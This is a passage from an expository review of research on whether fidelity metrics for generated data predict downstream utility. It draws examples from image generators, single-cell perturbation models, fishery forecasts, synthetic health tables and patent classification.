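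Their main experiment starts with a generator that has no faults. They drew four equal-sized sets from one artificial problem with two classes and 40 features: the original training data, further real data, a test set, and a set labelled "generated". They then replaced a growing share of the generated set with exact copies of the training data, in twelve steps, and recorded their predictions before looking at the results. The classifier labelled each point by a vote among its five nearest examples.

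As the share of copies grew, Utility fell and Similarity rose, with rank correlations of −1.00 and +1.00. MMD, precision, recall, coverage and the Vendi score, a measure of variety, also improved. Adding slight noise to the copies changed little. Copies look closer to the real data than fresh samples from the true distribution would, because they match real examples exactly, but they give the classifier no new information.

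Two results differed from what Simionescu and Costa expected. Quality tended to fall, with a rank correlation of −0.70, instead of staying about the same. Indistinguishability fell with copying in this experiment but rose in a separate set of runs that varied the sample size and the classifier. Utility also fell much less regularly across different classifiers than across different ways of scoring one classifier. The finding that resemblance rises while usefulness falls is therefore solid for Similarity and the older metrics but unsettled for Indistinguishability.

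*A Calibrated Memorization Index (MI) for Detecting Training Data Leakage* (2026) reports the same result for medical scans, where FID and MMD improved as the share of duplicated scans rose. The traditional safeguard, printing each generated image beside its nearest training image, is weak. Theis and colleagues found that moving the crop of a small photograph by two pixels, a change that is hard to see, was enough to give it a different nearest neighbour. A generator that stored shifted copies of its training images would therefore pass this check.

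Other defects had different effects:

- **Wrong labels.** Simionescu and Costa flipped the labels of some generated samples and left the features alone. Quality and Utility fell. Every score that uses only the features stayed exactly where it was, and FID would do the same.
- **Noise and collapse.** When they added noise to the features, or replaced many samples in a class with copies of one, all four GUIDE measures fell. For these defects, resemblance and usefulness agree.
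- **Collapse that doesn't matter.** In a smaller test, the task was to separate typical points from outliers. They replaced more and more of the 10,000 samples with duplicates, and Indistinguishability dropped from 0.24 to 0. Quality and Utility stayed at 1.00 throughout, because the duplicates were enough to learn where the boundary lay.

In the last case, a fidelity metric correctly detects a fault that the user does not care about. This is as much a failure to predict utility as the copying result, though it does less harm.

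Even the train-on-synthetic score can miss differences in how useful synthetic data is. Simionescu and Costa compared two simple ways of making new examples from existing ones. SMOTE, the usual method, places a new point on the line between two examples of the same class. The alternative adds the difference between an example and its neighbour to a third example, so new points can fall outside those lines. On a problem with two interleaved spirals, both methods had a perfect train-on-synthetic score (Quality) of 1.00, but Utility was 0.41 for SMOTE and 0.73 for the alternative.

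### Nine trained image generators

Simionescu and Costa also ran GUIDE on generators they had trained themselves, without planting anything. They got the following results on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

| Generator | FID (lower is better) | Recall | Quality | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM (diffusion) | 6.67 | 0.122 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| UNet-CFG (diffusion) | 9.62 | 0.093 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
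| StyleGAN2-lite (GAN) | 19.26 | 0.002 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| Transformer2D (diffusion) | 20.13 | 0.065 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| DCGAN (GAN) | 21.62 | 0.078 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| WGAN-GP (GAN) | 42.62 | 0.017 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| VAE, convolutional | 182.67 | 0.000 | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| VAE, fully connected | 206.49 | 0.000 | 0.74 | 0.00 |
| VAE, residual | 374.51 | 0.000 | 0.77 | 0.00 |

KID ranks the nine models in the same order as FID. StyleGAN2-lite came third on both, but adding its images to the real ones brought no gain. This may be because its images look reasonable individually but cover almost none of the variety in the real collection, as its low recall suggests. Recall isn't a reliable guide either, since DCGAN has higher recall than Transformer2D but is no more useful than StyleGAN2-lite.

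But FID did fairly well here. The three generators with any Utility are among the four with the best FID, and the rank correlation between FID and Utility is about 0.65 when lower FID counts as better. Quality follows FID less closely. The blurry images from all three VAEs, with FIDs between 183 and 375, were better training data than DCGAN's images, with an FID of 22.

Because of the cutoff, generators whose images made the classifier worse get the same score of zero as generators whose images made no difference. The classifier was a collection of 300 decision trees, and a neural network might have gained from images that the trees couldn't use. Each generator was trained only once, so the reported spread doesn't include variation between training runs.

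Utility gains were very small on simpler images. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, only DCGAN had a positive Utility, at 0.02, and it also had the best FID. On MNIST, StyleGAN2-lite, which ranked eighth on FID, and WGAN-GP, which ranked first, tied for the highest Utility at 0.09.

### Twelve metrics, thirty checks

Räisä and colleagues tested six pairs of metrics, each with one metric for realism and one for variety. The pairs include the commonly used versions of precision, recall and coverage, but not FID. The researchers collected failures reported in earlier papers, added a few of their own, and turned each into a small artificial test with a pass mark that a program could check. One test moves a bell curve away from an identical one. Others add an outlier, remove 9 of 10 clusters, or place a sphere inside a ring.

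Each test can have several pass criteria, and there are 30 criteria per metric in total. A metric might have to move in the right direction, reach roughly 0 or 1 in extreme cases, or stabilize once there are 1,000 real data points. Density, a variant of precision that counts how many of the balls around real points contain each generated point, did best but failed 12. The worst three metrics, all measures of variety, each failed 21.

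All twelve passed the plainest test, in which one bell curve moves away from another. All six realism metrics and none of the variety metrics responded correctly when one wide cluster replaced two narrow ones. Three tests defeated everything:

- **One different feature among many.** The real and generated data differ greatly in one feature and match in all the others. Räisä and colleagues suspect that the matching features drown the difference, because nearly all the metrics rest on ordinary straight-line distance. The arithmetic supports them. Suppose that the odd feature differs by 5, which adds 25 to a squared distance. A hundred matching features with a standard deviation of 1 add about 200, give or take 28.
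- **Overlapping cubes.** Two cubes share 20% of their volume, so a metric should return about 0.2. In 64 dimensions, cubes with that overlap are out of line by only 2.5% along each side. Every point is close to points of the other cube, though most of the volume lies outside it.
- **Rounded numbers.** The generated data are whole numbers and the real data are not, or the other way round. This matters for tables, in which ages and counts are whole numbers. Most of the metrics failed only when the rounding was very fine.

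The metrics' scales were also unreliable. In 64 dimensions, one realism metric scored at most about 0.5 even for perfect data, while in fewer dimensions a score of 0.5 meant that the data were bad. Density should be near 1 for good data, but it reached about 200 in some high-dimensional cases where the two distributions differed.

Räisä and colleagues therefore advise against using any of these metrics to decide whether a generator is good enough. To choose between generators, they suggest listing the faults that would matter, avoiding metrics that miss them, and computing all the remaining metrics to see if they agree. Improved precision, the version described earlier, is a reasonable choice if the concern is missing clusters but a poor one if there are outliers. Anyone preparing the data should also check how much the scores depend on the number of real examples, because some metrics were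 still changing at 10,000.

They answer the objection that toy data prove little about real data by arguing that a metric that fails in easy cases is unlikely to work in harder ones. That is persuasive for the first test, since real tables often have one column that matters. It is much less persuasive for the cubes, because a metric could return 0.9 where the right answer is 0.2 and still rank ten generators correctly, which is all most people want from it.

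### When an average beats a repeat of the experiment

Biologists can now switch a gene on or off in living cells and measure how thousands of other genes respond in each cell. They want a model to predict the response to changes they haven't tried, so they can choose which experiments to run. In several benchmarks, large neural networks often scored worse than simply predicting the average over all the altered cells, whichever gene was altered.

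In *Diversity by Design*, Mejia, Miller and colleagues (2025) included a prediction that should be hard to beat. They split the cells that received a given change into two halves and used one half to predict the other. This is in effect a repeat of the experiment, so no model should be expected to do much better. Yet in one widely used data set, with 64 cells per change, this prediction had a larger squared error than every other prediction they compared, including the overall average and even untreated cells.

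Suppose that altering a gene shifts only 25 of the 8,192 measured genes, by one unit each. The overall average misses the shift, so its squared errors add up to about 25. The repeat captures the shift but is noisy because it averages only 32 cells. If individual cells have a variance of 0.2, each gene's average has a variance of 0.2/32, or about 0.006, and the squared errors over 8,192 genes add up to about 51. The repeat's total squared error is about twice that of the overall average, almost entirely because of noise in genes that the alteration doesn't affect. On the 25 genes that do respond, the repeat's error is 0.16, while the overall average's is still 25.

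Mejia and colleagues tested this by correcting the overall average for the 25 genes that responded most (0.3% of the total). The correction affected ordinary squared error much less than their weighted version, which weights each gene by how strongly its activity under a given change differs from its activity under all the other changes. With those weights, the untreated cells come last, the overall average scores about zero, and the repeat comes first. For one weak change, to the gene MRPL23, the two halves are almost uncorrelated across all genes but strongly correlated across the five genes that truly respond.

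The other popular score, the correlation between predicted and real changes from untreated cells, fails for a different reason. Almost any alteration shifts the cells in a common way, perhaps because the procedure itself disturbs them. The average of all altered cells includes this common shift, so it correlates well with the response to any single alteration. In 10,000 simulated data sets, the average's score rose with the size of the common shift (r = 0.54), as it did when the researchers enlarged or shrank the shift in two real data sets (0.63 and 0.58). They recommend measuring changes from the average of all altered cells instead of from untreated ones. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) does this and also scores the 20 most affected genes separately.

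Training on the weighted error also helped when Mejia and colleagues retrained GEARS, a network that predicts responses from known relations between genes. On pairs of genes whose single effects the network had seen, its median score rose from −0.07 to 0.56, where 1 is perfect and predicting the overall average scores at or just below 0. On genes it had never seen, the gain was smaller, and the network beat the average only for the 5% of changes with the widest effects.

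The restored order depends partly on the choice of weights, which reflects the assumption that the responding genes are the ones that matter. A biologist looking for a drug target would probably agree, but nobody in this study chose a target and tested it. The answer known in advance is that a repeat of the experiment should rank first, and the link between that ranking and better decisions rests on argument.

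*VCBench* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same disagreement between metrics in nine newer and older models. It compared two sets of withheld genes, one random and one chosen to be unlike the genes in training. On the unfamiliar genes, the average squared error was about 10% lower than on the random ones, but the overlap between predicted and real lists of the 50 most affected genes was 23% lower. The two sets contain different genes, and the unfamiliar ones may have had milder effects. Even so, someone who looked only at the error would conclude that the models did better on the harder test.

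For chemical compounds unlike those in training, two of the models got the direction of change right for about 81% of the affected genes, but their predicted responses were less than 30% of the true size. Squared error favors such small predictions when a model is uncertain. A third model got the overall size almost exactly right, but its direction was correct only 49% of the time, no better than chance. In one comparison of cancer cell lines, PRNet was best at finding affected genes and BioLORD was best at predicting overall expression.

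### A fishery that confirms the wrong model

A better metric would have helped in the experiments described so far. *The Forecast Trap* (Boettiger, 2022) simulates cases in which the better forecaster leads to the worse policy, even when forecasts are evaluated with a strictly proper score on outcomes the models have never seen.

In one experiment, a manager sets the catch for a single species of fish each year. The manager has two models of how the stock grows, and a computer works out the policy that would be best if each model were true. Boettiger ran 100 simulations of 100 years each. Model 2 forecast next year's stock far better than model 1, both with and without fishing. Yet managing by model 2 left fewer fish in the sea and earned much less money.

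If randomness is small and future income counts as much as present income, the best plan is to hold the stock at the size where it grows fastest and catch the growth. This policy depends only on where the growth curve peaks, so a model that gets the curve's height wrong everywhere can still lead to the right policy if its peak is in the right place.

A simplified example shows how the wrong model can also look right. Let x be the stock left in the water, in thousands of tonnes, and let the formulas give one year's growth.

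| | Growth curve | Stock left each year | Forecast growth | Actual growth, and catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True curve | 0.4x(1 − x/100) | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Poor forecaster | 0.2x(1 − x/100) | 50 | 5 | 10 |
| Good forecaster | 0.6x(1 − x/50) | 25 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

The poor forecaster is off by half every year, yet managing by its forecasts gives the best possible catch. Managing by the good forecaster loses a quarter of that catch, even though its forecasts are exactly right every year. Its errors would show at a stock of 50, where it predicts no growth, but a manager who follows it never lets the stock get that large. The flaw is harder to find in Boettiger's simulation, because model 2's curve is close to the true one over most of its range and differs mainly in where it peaks.

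Collecting more data led to worse results. Boettiger started a manager with 99% confidence in model 1, which had the better policy, and let the manager update that confidence by comparing forecasts with observations. A single update shifted nearly all of it to model 2. Boettiger reports the effect of learning as −58% of the value obtained by using model 1 alone. With 42 candidate models, the figure was −32%. If the true model had been among the candidates, it would have had both the best forecasts and the best policy, so the problem arises only when the true model is missing.

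The other example is closer to real management. A manager wants to catch striped bass and herring while protecting cormorants, which eat herring, and must fix the fishing effort in advance. The simulated ecosystem has five species, and the manager can't observe the herring. Model A correctly forecasts that the bass and cormorants will decline, but the policy based on it causes that decline and achieves 38% of the best possible result. Model B overestimates the bass and underestimates the cormorants, but the policy based on it is almost optimal.

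The guarantee on regret doesn't cover decisions like these, which change the outcome. Boettiger's remedies all involve looking beyond the current forecasts, by considering a wider range of models, trying actions that none of them recommends, or choosing policies that do acceptably under many models. A year of lighter fishing would show which forecaster in the table is the good one, but it would cost money, and Boettiger notes that experimenting isn't always a good idea.

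### Why the failures don't add up to a failure rate

A planted defect usually shows why a metric fails, since only one thing has changed, but it can't show how often the failure happens in practice. Räisä and colleagues took their tests largely from published failures, so failing 12 of the 30 marks doesn't mean a metric fails 40% of the time in use. Theis and colleagues built their k-means generator to exploit the Parzen score, and nobody would have trained it for any other purpose. Boettiger says that no collection of such examples can establish how common the trap is, though he expects it to be more common in systems that are complex, partly hidden and allow few kinds of action.

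Real generators also have many faults at once, in uncontrolled proportions. Poorly trained ones tend to produce noisy, badly labelled samples with little variety, and in the planted tests noise and collapse usually lowered both resemblance and usefulness. That may be why FID did better on the nine CIFAR-10 generators than the copying experiment would suggest.

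## Studies that train other models on generated data

Planting a defect can show why a metric fails, but measuring how well the metric works in practice requires ordinary generators. The most common practical test is to train another model on the generated data. Researchers make data with several generators, or several versions of one, and score each set for fidelity. They then train the same classifier or segmenter (a model that labels every pixel of an image) on each set, test it on real data, and check whether the fidelity scores rank the sets in the same order as the test results. Simionescu and Costa ran a small study of this kind with nine CIFAR-10 generators that they trained.

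Studies that train other models on generated data can answer different questions. Some train on generated data alone, and others add it to real data. Some compare several generators on one task, as a developer choosing a generator would, while others compare one generator's results across several tasks. The generated sets may also differ in size, and a larger set can train a better model even if each example is worse.

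### Images

Ravuri and Vinyals raised the problem early for images. They computed train-on-synthetic scores by replacing every photograph in the ImageNet training set with a generated image of the same class.

| Training images | Size in pixels | FID | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 128 × 128 | 1.61 | 68.8% |
| BigGAN-deep | 128 × 128 | 4.22 | 40.6% |
| HAM | 128 × 128 | 46.05 | 54.1% |
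| Real | 256 × 256 | 2.47 | 73.1% |
| BigGAN-deep | 256 × 256 | 11.78 | 42.7% |
| VQ-VAE-2 | 256 × 256 | 38.05 | 54.8% |

At both sizes, the generator with the much worse FID produced the better training data, by 12 or 13 percentage points. FID should have done well here, because its features come from a network trained on the same task, classifying ImageNet photographs. (The paper's abstract swaps two figures. With BigGAN-deep at the larger size, top-1 accuracy fell by 41.6% of its original value. The 27.9% fall is in top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the true label is among the classifier's five best guesses.)

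The likely reason is that HAM and VQ-VAE-2 produce more varied images than BigGAN-deep. BigGAN-deep is a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to make images that a second network can't tell from real ones, and it can do this with convincing pictures of only part of a class. HAM and VQ-VAE-2 are trained to maximise likelihood, which heavily penalises a model for leaving out any kind of real image. Ravuri and Vinyals also found particular classes that BigGAN-deep had failed to capture. FID can't identify these classes because it gives one score for the whole collection.

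Developers more often choose between versions of one generator, usually by keeping the one with the lowest FID. *A Pragmatic Note on Evaluating Generative Models with Fréchet Inception Distance* tests this practice on retinal photographs, using a classifier that detects glaucoma serious enough to refer to a specialist. The training set had 78,537 photographs without such glaucoma and only 2,616 with it, so the researchers added 75,921 generated glaucoma images to balance the two groups. They measured the classifier's F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of its positive calls that are right and R is the share of true cases it finds. A second task, which used a third generator, was to mark the layers of the retina in cross-sectional scans.

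The StyleGAN3 versions were ten checkpoints saved during one training run, and the versions of the two diffusion models used seven different numbers of denoising steps. The ideal τ is again −1.

| Generator and task | Range of FID | τ for FID | τ for the best of seven metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN3, glaucoma | 176 to 17 | +0.69 | +0.64 |
| Medfusion (diffusion), glaucoma | 149 to 68 | −0.24 | −0.43 |
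| DDPM (diffusion), retinal layers | 213 to 126 | −0.14 | −0.33 |

For StyleGAN3, better metric scores went with lower downstream utility. A τ of +0.69 among ten checkpoints means that the checkpoint with the worse FID was more useful in 38 of the 45 pairs. The reversal is statistically significant, although all ten checkpoints come from a single run. The researchers don't claim to know the cause, but they suggest that the later checkpoints may have produced less varied images, too few difficult cases, or images that didn't quite match their labels.

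The diffusion results are weaker evidence against the metrics. With seven versions, τ needs an absolute value of about 0.7 to be significant at the 5% level, so a moderately good metric would usually fail this test. Replacing FID with a newer metric didn't help much. The seven metrics used four feature networks, including one trained on retinal images, and they mostly ranked the versions similarly. In all but one of 63 pairwise comparisons of metrics, τ was above 0.5.

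The land-cover models in *Benchmarking the Alignment of Data-Quality Metrics, Human Judgment and Land-Cover Segmentation Performance* did slightly better with added images from U-Net GAN, the generator with the worst FID. This shows that adding 80,192 poor satellite images to the same number of real ones can help a little, but it doesn't show that the poor images are better training data.

| Training data | FID | F1 |
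|---|---|---|
| Real | 2.09 | 76.5 |
| Real + StyleGAN3 | 12.12 | 77.7 |
| Real + StyleGAN3 + U-Net GAN | 13.19 | 77.2 |
| Real + U-Net GAN | 21.27 | 77.6 |
| StyleGAN3, varied selection | 16.68 | 74.8 |
| StyleGAN3, all images | 16.85 | 73.2 |
| U-Net GAN | 72.23 | 54.3 |

Among the sets with only generated images, those with a lower FID have a higher F1 score, and the set with the worst FID has the lowest F1 score, both by a wide margin. The F1 scores of the three mixtures differ by at most 0.5, which is within the reported spread, so their order means little.

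Even when FID ranks training sets correctly, it may not reflect how much they differ in usefulness, as the two StyleGAN3 sets show. One was a pool of 300,000 images, and the other was 100,000 varied images selected from that pool. Models trained on the selection did better than models trained on the whole pool, but FID was almost identical for the two sets, and people rated the selection as slightly less realistic. FID can also change when images are altered in ways that don't matter. Rotating real test images raised their FID from 2.09 to 36.51, although a satellite image has no natural top or bottom. People shown an image and a rotated copy recognised the same scene 94% of the time, compared with 97% for unaltered pairs.

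Deliberately making generated images less realistic can make them more useful for training. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) repainted generated photographs in the style of other pictures, which worsened FID. On TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs, classifiers trained only on generated images were most accurate when 80% of those images had been repainted, which gave an FID of 28.87. They were most robust to corrupted test images when all the training images had been repainted. A classifier that has seen an object in many textures probably relies less on texture, which noise and blur destroy.

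Wrong labels, by contrast, harm training without changing how the images look. *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) studies diffusion models trained on photographs with a growing share of wrong labels. When half the labels were wrong, FID rose only from 3.49 to 3.62 on CIFAR-10 and from 5.38 to 6.28 on CIFAR-100. Classification accuracy fell, mainly because the generated images no longer matched their labels. Simionescu and Costa got the same result by flipping labels by hand, whereas these generators learned the mismatch from their training data.

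### A small classifier as the metric

Desai and Narendra (2026), in *Discriminative Span as a Predictor of Synthetic Data Utility via Classifier Reconstruction*, studied tasks with many negative examples and few positive ones. A common remedy is to edit negative images into positive ones, for example by adding the cloudy patches of pneumonia to a healthy chest X-ray. They built five such data sets: pneumonia, skin lesions, horses turned into zebras, apples turned into oranges, and cat photographs with a watermark. For each set, they trained three neural networks on the real negatives and generated positives, recorded the best F1 score, and checked which metrics correlated with it.

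One of the metrics was the accuracy of a linear probe, a simple classifier that works on the features of a network trained earlier for other purposes. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the probe classifies the image as positive if a learned weighted sum of those numbers is above a cutoff. Desai and Narendra trained the probe on generated positives and 80% of the real negatives, then tested it on real positives and the remaining negatives.

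| Feature network | Fréchet distance (ideal −1) | Linear probe (ideal +1) | Discriminative span (ideal +1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | +0.52 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| DINOv2 | +0.11 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| ResNet-18 | −0.96 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

The figure of +0.52 for Fréchet distance has the wrong sign, since it means sets further from the real data tended to give better classifiers. The probe does so well because it is a small version of the utility test. It learns from the same kind of data as the neural networks, and its accuracy on real images is nearly the quantity the researchers wanted to predict. The Fréchet distance measures how close the generated positives are to real positives in every respect, including many that are irrelevant to the task.

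For pneumonia, the edited X-rays had the smallest Fréchet distance of the five sets in CLIP's features, 5.4, because they were still X-rays. But they led to the worst F1 score, 0.64, compared with 0.89 to 0.99 for the other sets. The probe correctly classified only 49% of the real images using CLIP's features and 15% using DINOv2's. It had probably learned signs of editing rather than disease.

Because there are only five data sets, the pneumonia set also strongly affects the correlations. Without it, the Fréchet distance in CLIP's features has a correlation of −0.69 with F1, which is the right sign, and the probe's correlation is 0.87. Each data set also had its own task and its own way of making images, so the correlations measure how well the metrics predict which of five tasks will go well. The probe may be less accurate at choosing among generators for one task. The F1 scores are also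 in some doubt, because an appendix describes the test positives as generated too. The low score on pneumonia suggests that the test positives were real, since a network should be able to tell edited X-rays from untouched ones fairly easily.

The probe needs a supply of real positives for testing, and these are scarce in exactly the tasks that call for generated ones. Desai and Narendra propose the discriminative span as an alternative. They first train a linear classifier on real images, and its weights form an arrow that points from negative towards positive in feature space. Each edit also gives an arrow, from the original image to its edited version. The span measures how well a combination of edit arrows can reproduce the classifier's arrow. If w is the classifier's arrow, w′ is its best reproduction and θ is the angle between them, then

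$$\text{Span}=1-\frac{\lVert w-w'\rVert}{\lVert w\rVert}=1-\sin\theta$$

In CLIP's features, the span was 0.72 for zebras, an angle of about 17°, and 0.21 for pneumonia, an angle of about 52°. The angles are approximate because the researchers also used a method that stabilises the estimate. Computing the span doesn't require a separate set of real positives for testing, but training the first classifier still requires some. Like the probe, the span does better than the Fréchet distance because it uses knowledge of the task.

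### Tables and health records

El Emam, Mosquera and colleagues (2022), in *Utility Metrics for Evaluating Synthetic Health Data Generation Methods*, reproduced the choice an analyst faces between several generators for one data set. They used 30 health data sets, with 87 to 44,842 patients each, and three generators: a GAN, a Bayesian network with privacy protection, and a method that builds a table column by column with decision trees. They made 20 tables per data set with each generator and averaged the results.

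The task was to predict a patient's outcome with logistic regression, a standard model in medical research that adds up weighted risk factors. The researchers measured its performance with AUROC and AUPRC. AUROC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient with the outcome than to one without it. AUPRC summarises the balance between finding true cases and raising false alarms. They measured utility as the gap between the scores of a model trained on real data and one trained on generated data, with a smaller gap being better.

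Across 30 data sets, all six fidelity metrics ranked the three generators in agreement with the utility ranking significantly more often than expected by chance. The reported test statistic, L, shows how strong the agreement was, which statistical significance alone does not. L would be 420 if a metric's ranking matched the utility ranking on every data set, and about 360 if the metric ranked the generators at random. Without ties, the average Spearman's ρ over the data sets is L/60 − 6.

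| Fidelity metric | Average ρ with AUROC gap | Average ρ with AUPRC gap |
|---|---|---|
| Hellinger distance | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Cluster analysis | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Prediction error of a real-or-generated classifier | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Propensity error | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| MMD | 0.40 | 0.53 |

These are good results for fidelity metrics, though an analyst who relied on the best one would still sometimes choose the wrong generator. Combining the rankings of several metrics helped very little. The best metric was the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. El Emam and colleagues computed it after fitting a Gaussian copula, a model of how the columns vary together, to each table. That may be why it did best, since logistic regression depends on such relations between columns.

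The researchers chose three very different generators because they expected large differences in utility, which are easier to rank. They tested only one kind of prediction model and didn't test whether the metrics can be used to tune the settings of a single generator. El Emam co-founded and holds equity in Replica Analytics, a company that took part in the study.

Florean, Forsman and Herold (2024), in *On Population Fidelity as an Estimator*, compared nine metrics with the F1 scores of classifiers trained on generated tables and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. Cluster analysis and a measure called cross-classification were the most consistent, but their correlations were moderate at best and varied considerably from one data set to another. Florean and colleagues add that the metrics may be precise enough to show trends among generated sets made from the same original data. El Emam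 and colleagues tested that kind of comparison, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to.

Results from newer generators fit this pattern. In *Developing a Framework for Assessing Synthetic Tabular Data*, McLamb and Spurlock (2025) ran five generators on eight small public data sets. They scored how well each generator preserved the correlations between columns, from 0 (a perfect match) to 1. They then compared each generator's train-on-synthetic score with the accuracy of classifiers trained on real tables.

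| Generator | Mean correlation error over the data sets | Average loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TabSyn | 0.059 | 1.2% |
| TVAE | 0.066 | 2.2% |
| CTAB-GAN | 0.080 | 3.3% |
| CTGAN | 0.118 | larger |
| TableGAN | 0.164 | larger |

In the published figures, the order is the same in both columns on average, but individual data sets can differ. On Sonar, a set of 208 sonar readings, TabSyn had a larger correlation error than TVAE, but classifiers trained on its data were more than 11% more accurate than those trained on the real table. A gain that large from so few rows may be partly luck.

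### Statistical tests on generated tables

Many people want generated tables for research, for example to test whether a treatment is linked to recovery. Analyses of these tables must produce valid confidence intervals and p-values as well as accurate predictions. A generator can match the real data closely without meeting this requirement.

Suppose a hospital fits a generator to n real records and releases m generated ones, and an analyst estimates the average of some measurement from them. The generator learned that average from n patients, so its version is off by a random amount with variance σ²/n, where σ is the standard deviation of the measurement. Drawing m rows adds a further error:

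$$\text{true variance}=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2}{m},\qquad \text{variance the software assumes}=\frac{\sigma^2}{m}$$

Standard software treats m generated rows as m patients. If n is the number of real patients, a test that should give a false positive 5% of the time does so 17% of the time when m = n and 55% of the time when m = 10n. Releasing more rows makes the problem worse, because the analyst becomes more confident while the number of real patients stays the same. The generator in this example is unbiased, and its output could pass any comparison with real data. The analyst needs to know n, which no comparison of the two distributions reveals.

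In *The Real Deal Behind the Artificial Appeal*, Decruyenaere, Dehaene and colleagues (2023) found in simulations that the rate of false positives was unacceptably high even when the estimates were unbiased. Multiplying the standard error by √(1 + m/n) solves the problem in the example above, but they found that a correction factor from earlier work didn't solve it for deep neural generators. One reason is that estimates based on these generators approach the truth more slowly as the data grow.

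If the generator's error shrinks more slowly than the correction assumes, the test becomes less reliable as the hospital collects more data. Suppose that σ is 1, m equals n, and the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−0.4) instead of the usual n^(−0.5). The corrected test's false positive rate is then 14% for 100 records and 31% for 10,000.

*Debiasing Synthetic Data Generated by Deep Generative Models* (2024) explains that deep generators are trained on a general criterion such as prediction error, which doesn't make them accurate for the particular quantity an analyst wants to estimate. Its researchers knew of no earlier method that guaranteed valid inference from tables made by such generators. *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference* (2026) warns that analysts who mix generated rows with real ones and treat both alike can also get biased estimates and invalid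 tests.

A more recent approach measures the generator's errors directly. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) uses past tasks that have both generated and real answers, with examples from opinion polling and the evaluation of AI systems. It uses the errors on those tasks, rather than how real the data look, to set the width of the interval for a new task. This works only if the new task resembles the past ones.

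### Patent text

Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2026), in *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?*, used language models to write extra training documents for a classifier that assigns patents to 64 categories. They varied the number of real patents from 165 to 9,566 and compared 14 generated sets at each level. Seven configurations of six language models each produced two of these sets, one by writing new documents for given categories and one by paraphrasing the real patents. They measured fidelity with MMD, computed on numerical representations of the texts, where lower values mean a closer match. They measured gain as the increase in the classifier's micro F1, which pools the decisions for all the categories.

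| Real patents | F1, real patents only | F1, best generated set added | Correlation between MMD and gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 165 | 0.120 | 0.702 | +0.95 |
| 781 | 0.239 | 0.763 | −0.50 |
| 1,409 | 0.637 | 0.793 | −0.73 |
| 9,566 | 0.876 | 0.883 | −0.05 |

With 165 real patents, the generated sets that looked least like real patents helped the most, but with 1,409, the sets that looked most like them did. The difference between the correlations at these two sizes is far too large to be chance. The later correlations are less certain. With 14 sets, the 95% interval for the correlation of −0.50 runs from about −0.81 to +0.04.

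The reversal comes mostly from the number of documents. With 165 patents to work from, paraphrasing produced about 400 documents, and writing from scratch produced 22,000 to 28,000. The paraphrases were much closer to real patents, with an average MMD of 0.028 compared with 0.071, but they were too few to train on, and the main classifier's F1 score fell to zero. The correlation of +0.95 therefore comes from comparing a small set of faithful texts with a large set of less faithful ones, and isn't evidence that less faithful text is better.

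Yousefiramandi and Cooney also tested how much of the gain came from quantity alone. They copied the 165 real patents at random until the set was as large as an augmented one, and the F1 score reached 0.678. The set augmented with generated text scored only 0.024 higher. At a fixed total size, the best mixture was 20–30% real text and the rest generated, while generated text alone scored 0.290. Copying helped a second classifier, ModernBERT, much less. It scored 0.354 with copied patents and 0.622 with the best generated set, so the share of the gain due to quantity depends on the classifier.

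Other fidelity scores did poorly. A language model graded 16,000 generated documents for technical plausibility, novelty and fit with the assigned categories. The average grade had a correlation of only 0.24 with classification performance. Fit had the highest correlation, at 0.58, while plausibility barely predicted performance, at 0.13. The model's ratings for fit barely differed between generators, which limits any correlation. The model also graded one document at a time, so it couldn't detect a set of good documents that were all alike.

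MAUVE, a common metric for text, was uninformative. It sorts real and generated texts into clusters and compares how often each cluster occurs. Every set scored below 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, including those that raised F1 by more than half a point. Other work has found MAUVE fragile. *SOL* (2026), which proposes a competing metric, shows that the same model's score changes with the number of samples and clusters and hasn't settled even at 5,000 samples. In *ACTG-ARL* (2025), the same generated text scored higher on MAUVE with weaker text-representation models, and the models in common use cut off each text after 75 to 256 tokens (word pieces), which leaves out most of a patent.

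The same documents that improved classification made search worse. When Yousefiramandi and Cooney added them to a collection of patents, a measure of how well the search ranked relevant documents fell from 0.525 to 0.360. Part of the fall comes from having more documents to search through, but results were also 3% to 10% worse when they trained the search model on generated pairs and searched only real patents. Documents counted as relevant if they shared categories, which is a stand-in for the searches that patent examiners do. *Synthetic Tabular Data* (2025) also notes that one generated data set can have very different utility for different tasks. Since classification improved while search got worse, a single fidelity score can't track utility for both.

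The researchers repeated part of the study on scientific abstracts with 336 categories. The gain again shrank as real data grew, from 0.187 with 652 abstracts to 0.041 with 1,630. They didn't compute the correlation with MMD for the abstracts, so the evidence for the change of sign comes only from the patents.

### Where fidelity predicted utility

Fidelity metrics and downstream utility agreed most consistently when the generated sets had the same size, came from the same real data and served the same purpose, and when their quality differed widely. *From Natural Images to Medical Scans* (2026) reports such a case. Two versions of one diffusion model each generated 100,000 medical images with the same mix of 19 conditions. The version that started from a network trained on ordinary photographs had an FID of 40.8, and the version trained from scratch had an FID of 72.7. Classifiers trained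 on their images had F1 scores, averaged over the conditions, of 0.47 and 0.43 respectively. The version with the better FID also produced the better classifier, but a classifier trained on real images scored 0.72, so a 44% reduction in FID closed only about a seventh of the gap between generated and real training data. With only two models to compare, the FID and F1 rankings would also agree by chance half the time.

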